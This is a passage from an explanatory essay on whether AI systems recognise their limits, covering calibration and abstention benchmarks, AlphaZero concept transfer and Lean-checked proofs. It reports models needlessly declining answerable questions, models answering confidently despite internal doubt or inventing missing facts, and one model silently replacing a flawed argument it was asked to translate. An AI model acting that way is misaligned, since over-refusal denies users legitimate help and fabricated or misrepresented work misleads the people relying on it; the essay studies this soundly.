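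DiGiovanni and three colleagues have since proposed a method called *bracketing*, which *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) discusses. In the bottom-up version, the altruist sets aside everybody for whom it is unclear which option is better and adds up the effects on the rest. If a medicine will clearly help a patient and may help or harm people born centuries later, she counts only the patient and gives him the medicine. In the top-down version, she instead looks for the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly better. Bracketing lets the altruist act, but her choice depends on whom she can make predictions about. A superintelligent system that could foresee more consequences would have to set fewer people aside, and might therefore recommend the opposite choice. If its reasons concerned people born a thousand years from now, its designers could not check the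 recommendation by waiting for the results.

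## Language models asked questions they cannot answer

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions and count how often its confident answers are wrong, which Le Verrier never found out about his own.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues borrow an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. *Abstention* is declining to answer a question because one does not know enough to answer it.

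Suppose a model answers 200 questions and states its confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 points |
| 100% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 30 points |

This model's 60% confidence ratings are accurate, but three in ten of the answers it rates as certain are wrong. Squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averaging them over the 200 questions and taking the square root gives a calibration error of about 23 points. A model that gave every answer a 65% rating would have no calibration error, because 130 of the 200 answers are right, but its ratings would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

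Scale Labs computes this kind of calibration error for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the figures for 1 May 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 46% of the questions right and had an error of 51 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro got 44% right with an error of 38, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 36% right with an error of 47. The weakest models on the list had errors of nearly 80.

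Much of that improvement could come from accuracy alone. If a model always gave 100% confidence, raising its accuracy from 4% to 46% would cut its error from 96 points to 54, even though its confidence would still not reflect its limits. Gemini's error of 51 points is barely lower than that. GPT-5.4 Pro's confidence does reflect its limits to some extent, since its error is below the 56 points that constant certainty would have produced.

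### Newer models that may decline

*FinCutBench* (2026) asked five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance in January to September 2026, three times each. In one version the models had to choose one of four answers, and in the other they could also say "I don't know". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, got 54% right when it had to choose. When it could decline, it did so 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of its roughly 190 remaining answers were right. GPT-5.6 Terra, also from OpenAI, declined 64% of the time, and only 52% of its remaining answers were right.

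Astra can evidently identify some of the things it knows, but *EarthRecord* (2026) found that it may also decline to answer too readily. The questions were about changes visible in forty years of satellite images, and the models could retrieve the images and use other tools. For twelve of the questions the evidence was insufficient, and Astra correctly said so in all 36 of its attempts. Ten of the models did so in at least 30 attempts, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. However, Astra also abstained in 39% of its attempts at questions about recognising something on the ground. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra did much the same, and when these three models declined, they had usually not looked at any images.

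Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of the 36 attempts where the evidence was insufficient and in only 4% of the recognition attempts. Astra declined 25 of the recognition questions every time, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Astra probably stopped early on many of those 12 rather than reaching a real limit.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with the option to abstain, then replaced each right answer with another wrong one. A model that knew the subject should then have abstained far more often, since every other option was wrong. Abstention rose by only five points on average and by eleven at most. After a correction for testing eight models, the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

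The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the right answer was among the options, from never (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 63% of the time (Astra). GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained, and after the change it still chose a wrong answer about nine times in ten or more. But it declined 87% of the time in *FinCutBench*. A model may therefore often decline questions about recent financial events and still choose an answer to a question about sea ice that has no right option.

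### AbstentionBench and the cost of reasoning

These tests followed a larger one. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions are unanswerable for six kinds of reason:

- nobody knows the answer, and further details wouldn't help
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
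- the answer depends on personal opinion or experience
- the background information lacks a necessary detail
- it is unclear what the person asking wants to know

One example is a question about the dose for a dog that needs 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. Nobody can work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight. Researchers also made unanswerable versions of ordinary mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

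The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading systems in 2024, and open models of various sizes. Another language model classified each reply as an abstention or not. A reply could count as an abstention even if it gave a partial answer or only expressed uncertainty. People checked some of these classifications and found 88% of them correct, so small differences between models mean little. The main score was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that never answered anything would have perfect recall, but Kirichenko and colleagues also checked for needless abstention and found little of it.

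Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, and almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were generally no better. Versions of Llama, Meta's open model, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training had made the models more accurate but had reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects the training had concentrated on. When one of the reasoning models had more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the completed problem.

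The models sometimes noticed the gap, and their written reasoning often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain from the unsolvable ones. A user who saw only the final answer would think the model had misread the question, even though it had partly recognised the problem.

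Tülu 3's developers published a copy of the model from each stage of its training, which helps to locate the cause. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, although not on problems with missing details. It fell in the last stage, when the model earned rewards for answers that a program could verify. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards push models towards definite, confident answers. If every training problem has a right answer, a model is never rewarded for saying that a problem has none.

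When Kirichenko and colleagues gave models instructions describing when not to answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with little increase in needless abstention. They doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness, but the result suggests that the models could already identify some unanswerable questions and had been answering them anyway.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models should be expected to guess, given how developers train and grade them. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large amount of text. Some facts in that text, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This lower bound uses the same reasoning as the Good–Turing estimate.

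The result applies to models that are calibrated in a technical sense, as models usually are after this first stage. False answers are still avoidable, since a program that looked up correct answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never give one.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore gives a model a 1 in 365 chance of a point that it could not get by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

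The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t points and abstaining earns nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t = p(1 + t) − t

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

p > t/(1 + t)

With no penalty, the break-even confidence is zero and a model should always guess. A penalty of 1 point raises it to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state the required confidence and the penalty in the question itself. (They print a penalty of 2 for a confidence of 75%, but their own formula gives 3.)

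*FinCutBench* shows how ordinary grading treats a cautious model. Of the five models, Astra had the highest accuracy when it had to choose an answer (53.8%) and the lowest when it could decline (3.5%), because accuracy counts abstentions as failures. Whether Astra was too cautious depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, answering everything would have earned it 53.8 − 46.2 = 7.6 points per hundred questions, compared with about 3.5 for declining as it did. With a penalty of 3 points, answering everything would have lost it 85 points.

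Kalai and colleagues do not test their remedy. They describe how to test a model by giving it different confidence requirements and checking whether it answers the right questions under each. They say existing models may or may not pass.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), awards 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives nothing for an abstention, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The best score, out of a possible 100, has risen from 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44 for GPT-6 Astra, but newer models also know more facts, so the rise doesn't prove that they have become better at declining to answer when they don't know.

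Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with 67% of its answers right, so it must have answered wrongly about 24% of the time and abstained about 9% of the time. If it had answered wrongly instead of abstaining, it would have scored 34 instead of 43. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly three times in four. MiniCPM5-1B, a far smaller model, had the lowest such rate, at 1%, but a model can achieve that by declining to answer almost every question.

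Penalizing wrong answers may not be enough to change what a model does. In the tests on halting programs, the penalty for wrongly saying that a program always stops was so heavy that a model should have been well over 90% sure before giving that answer. Yet GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever answered "unknown".

### Invented terms and invented facts

A language model can produce a fluent account of something absent from its training data. To see how often this happens, Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, made up more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in an enormous collection of web pages, books and academic papers. They then asked models some questions that left open whether the thing existed ("Does the term 'X' actually exist?") and others that assumed it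 did ("What does 'X' mean?").

The six models that answered the full set wrongly accepted 16% of the invented items when asked whether they existed, and 33% when asked what they meant. The gap was often wider. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on a smaller set of invented terms, failed on 3% of the questions about existence and 35% of those about meaning. GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, failed on 4% and 55% on its low reasoning setting, and on 73% of questions such as where the thing was discovered. So a model may be able to tell that a term is invented and still explain it as if it were real.

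The scoring is a little harsh, because Jung and Gonen count any information about an invented term as an error. One of their terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor could sensibly interpret the phrase even if nobody had used it before. But an answer that names the place where something nonexistent was discovered is clearly an error.

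Replies that abstain can still be wrong about related things. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies counted as abstentions and found such false statements in 11. The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, much as Astra did with the satellite images. Web search often helps because it finds no trace of the invented term, but Jung and Gonen expect it to help less with rare real terms.

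False information can also hide a gap that a model would otherwise notice. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem mentions 14 items and no prices. When the question adds that Jones was born in Ohio and asks for the total in dollars, the model replies that nobody can determine it. When the question instead adds that Jones sells the items for $3 each, the model answers 42 without mentioning that the price wasn't in the problem.

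A person might do the same, because "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" sounds like permission to assume that price. But in similar tests with short texts, models sometimes wrote that the invented figure was in the text. The model seems to check mainly whether it has enough information to calculate an answer, and much less whether that information is right.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices and found that it made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. A comparable Llama model did so for about 13%, so small models don't have to fail this often. The device model almost never refused a question it could answer.

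Nonsense is harder to catch when it's written in technical language. Peter Gostev wrote BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real terms from law, medicine, finance, physics and software. Three language models judged whether each reply clearly rejected the question. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports that clear rejection rates ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top and GPT-5.4 at 48%. Switching on reasoning lowered the rate for several families of models. Newer models haven't always done better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

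*BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, argues that the scoring fails to separate noticing nonsense from a habit of refusing to engage. A model that points out the problem and then tries to work out what the person meant gets only partial credit. The top-scoring model was also one of the three judges. Sol may therefore have noticed more of the nonsense than its score suggests, although a user who received a long and helpful answer might have missed the nonsense entirely.

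### Missing facts and missing concepts

A model that declines to guess Kalai's birthday lacks a fact, but it knows what a birthday is and that the answer will be a date. A model that asks for the dog's weight has recognised that the question has no answer as it stands. The child who says there is a forced mate that she can't follow has instead recognised that her own understanding falls short of the subject.

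Researchers have measured how well models acknowledge that they lack a fact and identify questions that have no answer. None of the tests above measures whether a model can identify when it lacks the concepts a question requires. The invented terms in *PhantomBench* come closest, but the correct response to them is that they have no meaning. A real term that is rare in the model's training data is a better comparison, though a definition might still supply what the model lacks, as it would for the patient with the hospital letter.

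Good results on the existing tests are only weak evidence that a model would recognise a missing concept. Jung and Gonen found that models which abstain often on invented terms also abstain often on rare real ones. The correlation was 0.76 for rare terms and 0.32 for common ones, which suggests that models abstain partly because a word is unfamiliar. But a question can require a new concept without containing any unfamiliar words. Le Verrier understood every word when he asked why Mercury's perihelion moved faster than it should. He also had enough information to calculate the mass Vulcan would need, much as the model had enough to multiply 14 by 3. Nothing in his calculation pointed to the catch-all hypothesis.

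Poor results are more informative than good ones. A model that invents a missing price, or explains a term it can identify as fictitious, will probably do no better when it lacks the concepts a question requires, because that gap is harder to detect.

Designers could test for missing concepts more directly by training a model on text that leaves out a branch of mathematics, then giving it problems in ordinary language, only some of which need that branch. A model that recognized its limits would solve the problems it could and say that it lacked a method for the rest. One that didn't would apply a familiar method to the rest and get wrong answers. The solvable problems would have to look as strange as the others, or a model could pass by declining anything unfamiliar. Removing every trace of the branch from the training text would also be difficult, because mathematicians use ideas from one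 branch in many others.

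## AlphaZero's chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Human chess players lack some of the concepts that AlphaZero uses. The program, made by the AI company DeepMind, became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for such concepts and then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

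### Finding an idea that has no name

Researchers who look for a familiar concept inside a neural network can start with examples that people have labelled. People can't label examples of a concept that nobody has, so Schut and colleagues needed a method that works without labels. The forum post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* mentions the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should keep working on systems that surpass people.

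When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The layer that Schut and colleagues studied most has 16,384 of them. The researchers represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

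To find the weights, they used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move, which explores many possible continuations. They compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for weights that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step. For example, a tiny network might have three activations, which are (5, 3, 1) in the preferred line and (6, 1, 2) in a worse one. The weights (0, 2, −1) separate the two lines with scores of 5 and 0, and the weights (0, 1, 0) separate them with scores of 3 and 1. The method chooses the second set because its total size is smaller, and favoring smaller weights tends to remove irrelevant information. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the preferred line should have the lower score instead.

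Schut and colleagues took the starting positions from AlphaZero's own games, choosing those where two versions of the program picked different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. An idea that explained the different choices was therefore probably one AlphaZero learned late in training.

This produced many candidate concepts, and Schut and colleagues used two filters to discard most of them. The first was *teachability*. For each concept, they collected more positions in which the same weights separated the preferred line from a worse one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Training on these positions improved it much more than training on random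 positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for *novelty*. Schut and colleagues ran human games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from a limited number of directions from each set, and kept the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave a more accurate reconstruction than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

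Many of the candidates were ideas that people already knew, or patterns that applied to only one position, so the 97.6% doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is impossible to teach. The novelty filter is also imperfect, because an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could look new.

### Four world champions

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, 13 in all, with no overlap between players. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

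| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. White has the position the grandmaster was aiming for, except that Black's pawn has advanced one square. That makes Black's king more vulnerable, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White ends up better despite trading nine points for six on the usual scale. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed on h7.

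Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but said the pawn advance was "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that a person may not see exactly what the two positions have in common. They seem to have taught a concept they could describe only roughly.

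The evidence that the lessons helped is limited. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect, and each changed score was equally likely to have risen or fallen, eight or more rises out of ten would happen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual calculation can't give less than about 0.3 with this mix of rises and falls. At 0.3, the gain would still be more than twice the standard error.

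The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might start trying more surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that world champions look for unobvious moves anyway. In their test on the earlier version of AlphaZero, they addressed the same problem by also training it on random positions. A similar control for people would show some of the players equally surprising moves unrelated to the concepts in the final puzzles.

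The two falls in score don't show that those concepts were too difficult for people either. A player with an even chance of solving each puzzle would do worse on the second set of four than on the first about 36% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept.

### What people can learn from a machine

AlphaZero used plans that some of the world's best players had not considered. If the players' improvement was real, they were able to learn these ideas. The fact that no expert has a concept yet is therefore not enough to show cognitive closure, which is a permanent inability to form a concept.

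The study could hardly have found an idea that people can't learn. Its filters kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, and Schut and colleagues chose world champions because the ideas might be just within their reach. The concepts were also fairly close to existing chess knowledge. Strong players already know that they can provoke a weakness or sacrifice a queen, but the combination surprised them. The grandmasters could make sense of AlphaZero's plans once they saw them, unlike the child in the earlier story who watched a player resign and couldn't follow the winning line even when the players demonstrated it.

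Chess also makes it easy to show that AlphaZero is worth learning from, because it wins. But the puzzles measured only whether players chose its moves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test of whether a person has learned a concept. A model would discuss the concept with the person, give examples and set quizzes. The person would then predict whether new chess positions contained the concept. A player who had only become more adventurous would do badly.

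A later experiment did have a control group. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to play a game of ten moves through a network of links. Each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people rarely discover this because they tend to avoid losses.

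The players were divided into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three members of the first generation were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the scores of some members of the previous generation and chose one to copy. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people still used the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone, but it died out earlier in the other six. In each generation that learned from others, about 30% to 50% of the people in mixed populations described the strategy in writing, although the next generation never saw what they wrote. This suggests that many of them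 understood the strategy and were not just copying moves.

However, "accept losses now for larger gains later" is a familiar idea, stated in ordinary words. The experiment shows that people can pass on a discovery they would rarely have made themselves, which is easier than learning a new concept. Brinkmann and colleagues think a machine's discovery will last among people only if it is hard for them to find, possible for them to learn and visibly better than what they already do. They give AlphaFold as an example of a discovery that people have not learned. Scientists can use its superhuman predictions of protein shapes, but it has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

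The board game Go provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human players have since improved by abandoning some traditional strategies. It adds that models can now explain their moves in English, which should make learning from them easier. But Schut and colleagues point out that any description in existing words will make a new concept resemble old ones. A student might therefore be satisfied with an explanation that leaves out what was new, so testing the student on fresh positions would still be worthwhile.

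### Whether machines will think in human concepts

How much people can learn from advanced systems depends partly on how closely the systems' concepts resemble human ones. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, they will often be similar, because the world has features that almost any mind would find useful to represent. If so, "dog" is a natural category for anything that has to predict what dogs do, and temperature is a natural quantity for anything that has to predict how gases behave.

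AlphaZero provides some support. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its activations, even though nothing in its training encouraged it to play or think like a person. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) adds that people can interpret much of the internals of modern networks, and that different networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

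They also prove when a concept is certain to carry over from one mind to another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two separate parts of a gas, but each explains the connection between the parts with a different hidden quantity. Alice uses temperature, which meets two conditions:

- Either part of the gas is enough to determine the temperature.
- Once the temperature is known, the details of one part reveal nothing more about the other.

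Bob's quantity must carry all the information the two parts share, or it wouldn't fully explain the connection between them. The temperature is part of that information, so Bob's quantity determines it. Wentworth and Lorell show that this is guaranteed only if a concept meets both conditions. For instance, Bob could use a complete description of one part as his hidden quantity, so Alice's concept has to be recoverable from that part alone. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately true.

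Some useful concepts don't meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose somebody tosses a biased coin in two batches of a thousand tosses. The coin's exact bias explains why the batches resemble each other, but nobody could work it out exactly from either batch, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another mind's concepts will determine the bias.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the things they are explaining. A superintelligent system would presumably predict many things better than people do, and the theorem doesn't cover those. Even where it applies, one concept may determine another though no one can work out the second from the first. The child can see every piece on the board, and the position determines whether there is a forced mate, but she can't work out whether there is one.

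Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that AI and human chess concepts also diverge. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. They describe the network as drifting towards "alien representations". That may be right, but the network may also just stop representing a fact about the position once it has used it to choose a move. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that superhuman concepts have replaced human ones.

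Schut and colleagues compared the variety of AlphaZero's activations when it processed human games and its own. In the layer that gave them the most to study, activations from human games spanned 7,857 independent directions and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269, about 5% more. This suggests that AlphaZero's play contains something the human games lack, but it is a poor measure of how different the program is from human players, because both numbers describe how AlphaZero represents the games rather than how people think about them.

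*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that whether an advanced system develops concepts unlike ours depends on the subject. It will probably keep something like the human concepts of dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to recognise them. It is much more likely to invent new concepts in mathematics and fundamental physics, where people have repeatedly replaced their own. The essay also argues that new concepts are likely in specialised activities, and gives chess as an example of people inventing concepts for a particular purpose. AlphaZero complicates this prediction because it arrived at many human chess concepts by itself. However, it was trying to win the same game as people, and a system working on a problem that people have never considered would not have that reason to develop concepts like theirs.

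People can learn a concept that is alien to them at first. Nobody in Le Verrier's time had the idea of curved space-time, but physics students now learn it after studying a good deal of mathematics. The essay imagines a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a collection of electronics and has to explain how it works. She would have to teach her listeners many other concepts first. The grandmasters, by contrast, already had nearly everything they needed and learned from about a dozen positions. An advanced system might have to teach people hundreds of new concepts in the right order, and the experiments with chess and the network game don't show how far people could get.

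## Computer proofs that are checked but not followed

People can also rely on a machine's result without learning the ideas behind it, if they have some other way to check it. Mathematicians have faced this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if one existed, would contain at least one of them. The computer then took over a thousand hours to confirm that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map, and nobody could read through all its work.

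In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer proof of the four colour theorem was a proof at all. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could go through it from beginning to end. Tymoczko thought that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on an experiment, because the evidence for the crucial step was a computer program's successful run. A mistake in that program might have gone unnoticed.

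### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* makes such mistakes much less likely. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a programming language. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules, regardless of the author's skill or reputation. Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, describes a library in which people decide what to prove and AI systems write the code and run the reviews.

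Here is a short Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

"Nat" stands for the whole numbers from zero up, and ∃ means "there exists". The first three lines state the theorem that if a is twice some number m, and b is twice some number n, then a + b is twice some number k. The next two lines name the m and n that the assumptions provide. The last line gives m + n as the value of k and leaves the remaining arithmetic to "omega", an automated tool. Omega has to produce a detailed argument, which the kernel then checks. If the last line had given m instead of m + n, Lean would have rejected the proof.

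A computer can check a million steps as carefully as it checks these. Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust the kernel, but specialists can read its code and write independent checkers to compare with it. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished checking the whole four colour proof in another proof assistant, Coq. This doesn't fully answer Tymoczko, since the evidence is still that a machine ran a program, though the program is much better tested than one written for a single theorem.

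The child who couldn't follow the forced mate in four could check it in a similar way if she had a book listing the winner's answer to every possible reply. With about 30 legal replies at each of three turns, the book would contain about 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play. She would need only the rules of chess to confirm that each line was legal and ended in mate. She would then know that the mate was forced, without understanding how anyone could have found it.

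### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. *Twin primes* are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and mathematicians spent more than a century trying to prove that there are infinitely many. This would mean that for every number n, however large, there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. A careless author might write it like this:

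```
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ n : Nat, ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", → means "if ... then", and ∧ means "and". The last line is a complete and valid proof that chooses p = 0 for every n. The statement requires p and p + 2 to be prime only *if* p is greater than n. Zero is never greater than n, so the requirement never applies, and logicians count such a conditional as true. Writing "p > n ∧" instead of "p > n →" would have ruled out zero and made the theorem as hard as intended.

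One way to catch the mistake is to make the statement false and check whether the proof still works. If p + 2 becomes p + 1, the theorem should mean that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The proof still works, so the statement must be faulty. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, welcomes very short proofs and counterexamples that test its definitions.

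Such tests work because people already know a lot about primes. Suppose an AI introduces a new concept in 4,000 lines of definitions and proves a theorem about it. The kernel can confirm the proof even if nobody knows what the theorem is about. People could try the concept on familiar cases, but those cases might not distinguish it from a simpler concept. They would have to learn the new concept first, as the grandmasters tried to do with AlphaZero's ideas.

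### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof, and that checking it in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that the search took 88 hours and that another model needed 17 more to put the result into Lean.

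OpenAI published a written paper and Lean code that turned out to contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a simple example of how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of that argument. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

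Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. A lemma in the paper limits how sharply one quantity can vary, given limits on another quantity's rates of change. The paper uses four more levels of these rates (the rate of change, the rate at which that changes, and so on) than it controls in the result, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five more, so the Lean theorem is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both an inequality and the method of proving it. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean check can't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

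Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a Hindustan Times account of a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society on 29 October. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Clay Institute had not accepted the result when OpenAI announced it, but its rules call for two years of scrutiny after publication, so the lack of acceptance is little evidence either way. There is good reason to believe the theorem, but referees still need to check the written proof. People will mostly try to learn from the paper, and they may come to understand an argument that nobody has verified.

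Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could translate every mathematical text into Lean faithfully, because resolving some ambiguities is harder than the halting problem. A text might, for instance, refer to "the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes". A translator can't tell whether that phrase picks out a number without settling Goldbach's conjecture. This limit applies to handling every possible text, and doesn't prevent people from comparing one formal statement with the problem it is supposed to express. The Clay Institute had published a precise version of the Navier–Stokes problem that could be used for such a comparison.

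### Seven hundred manuscripts

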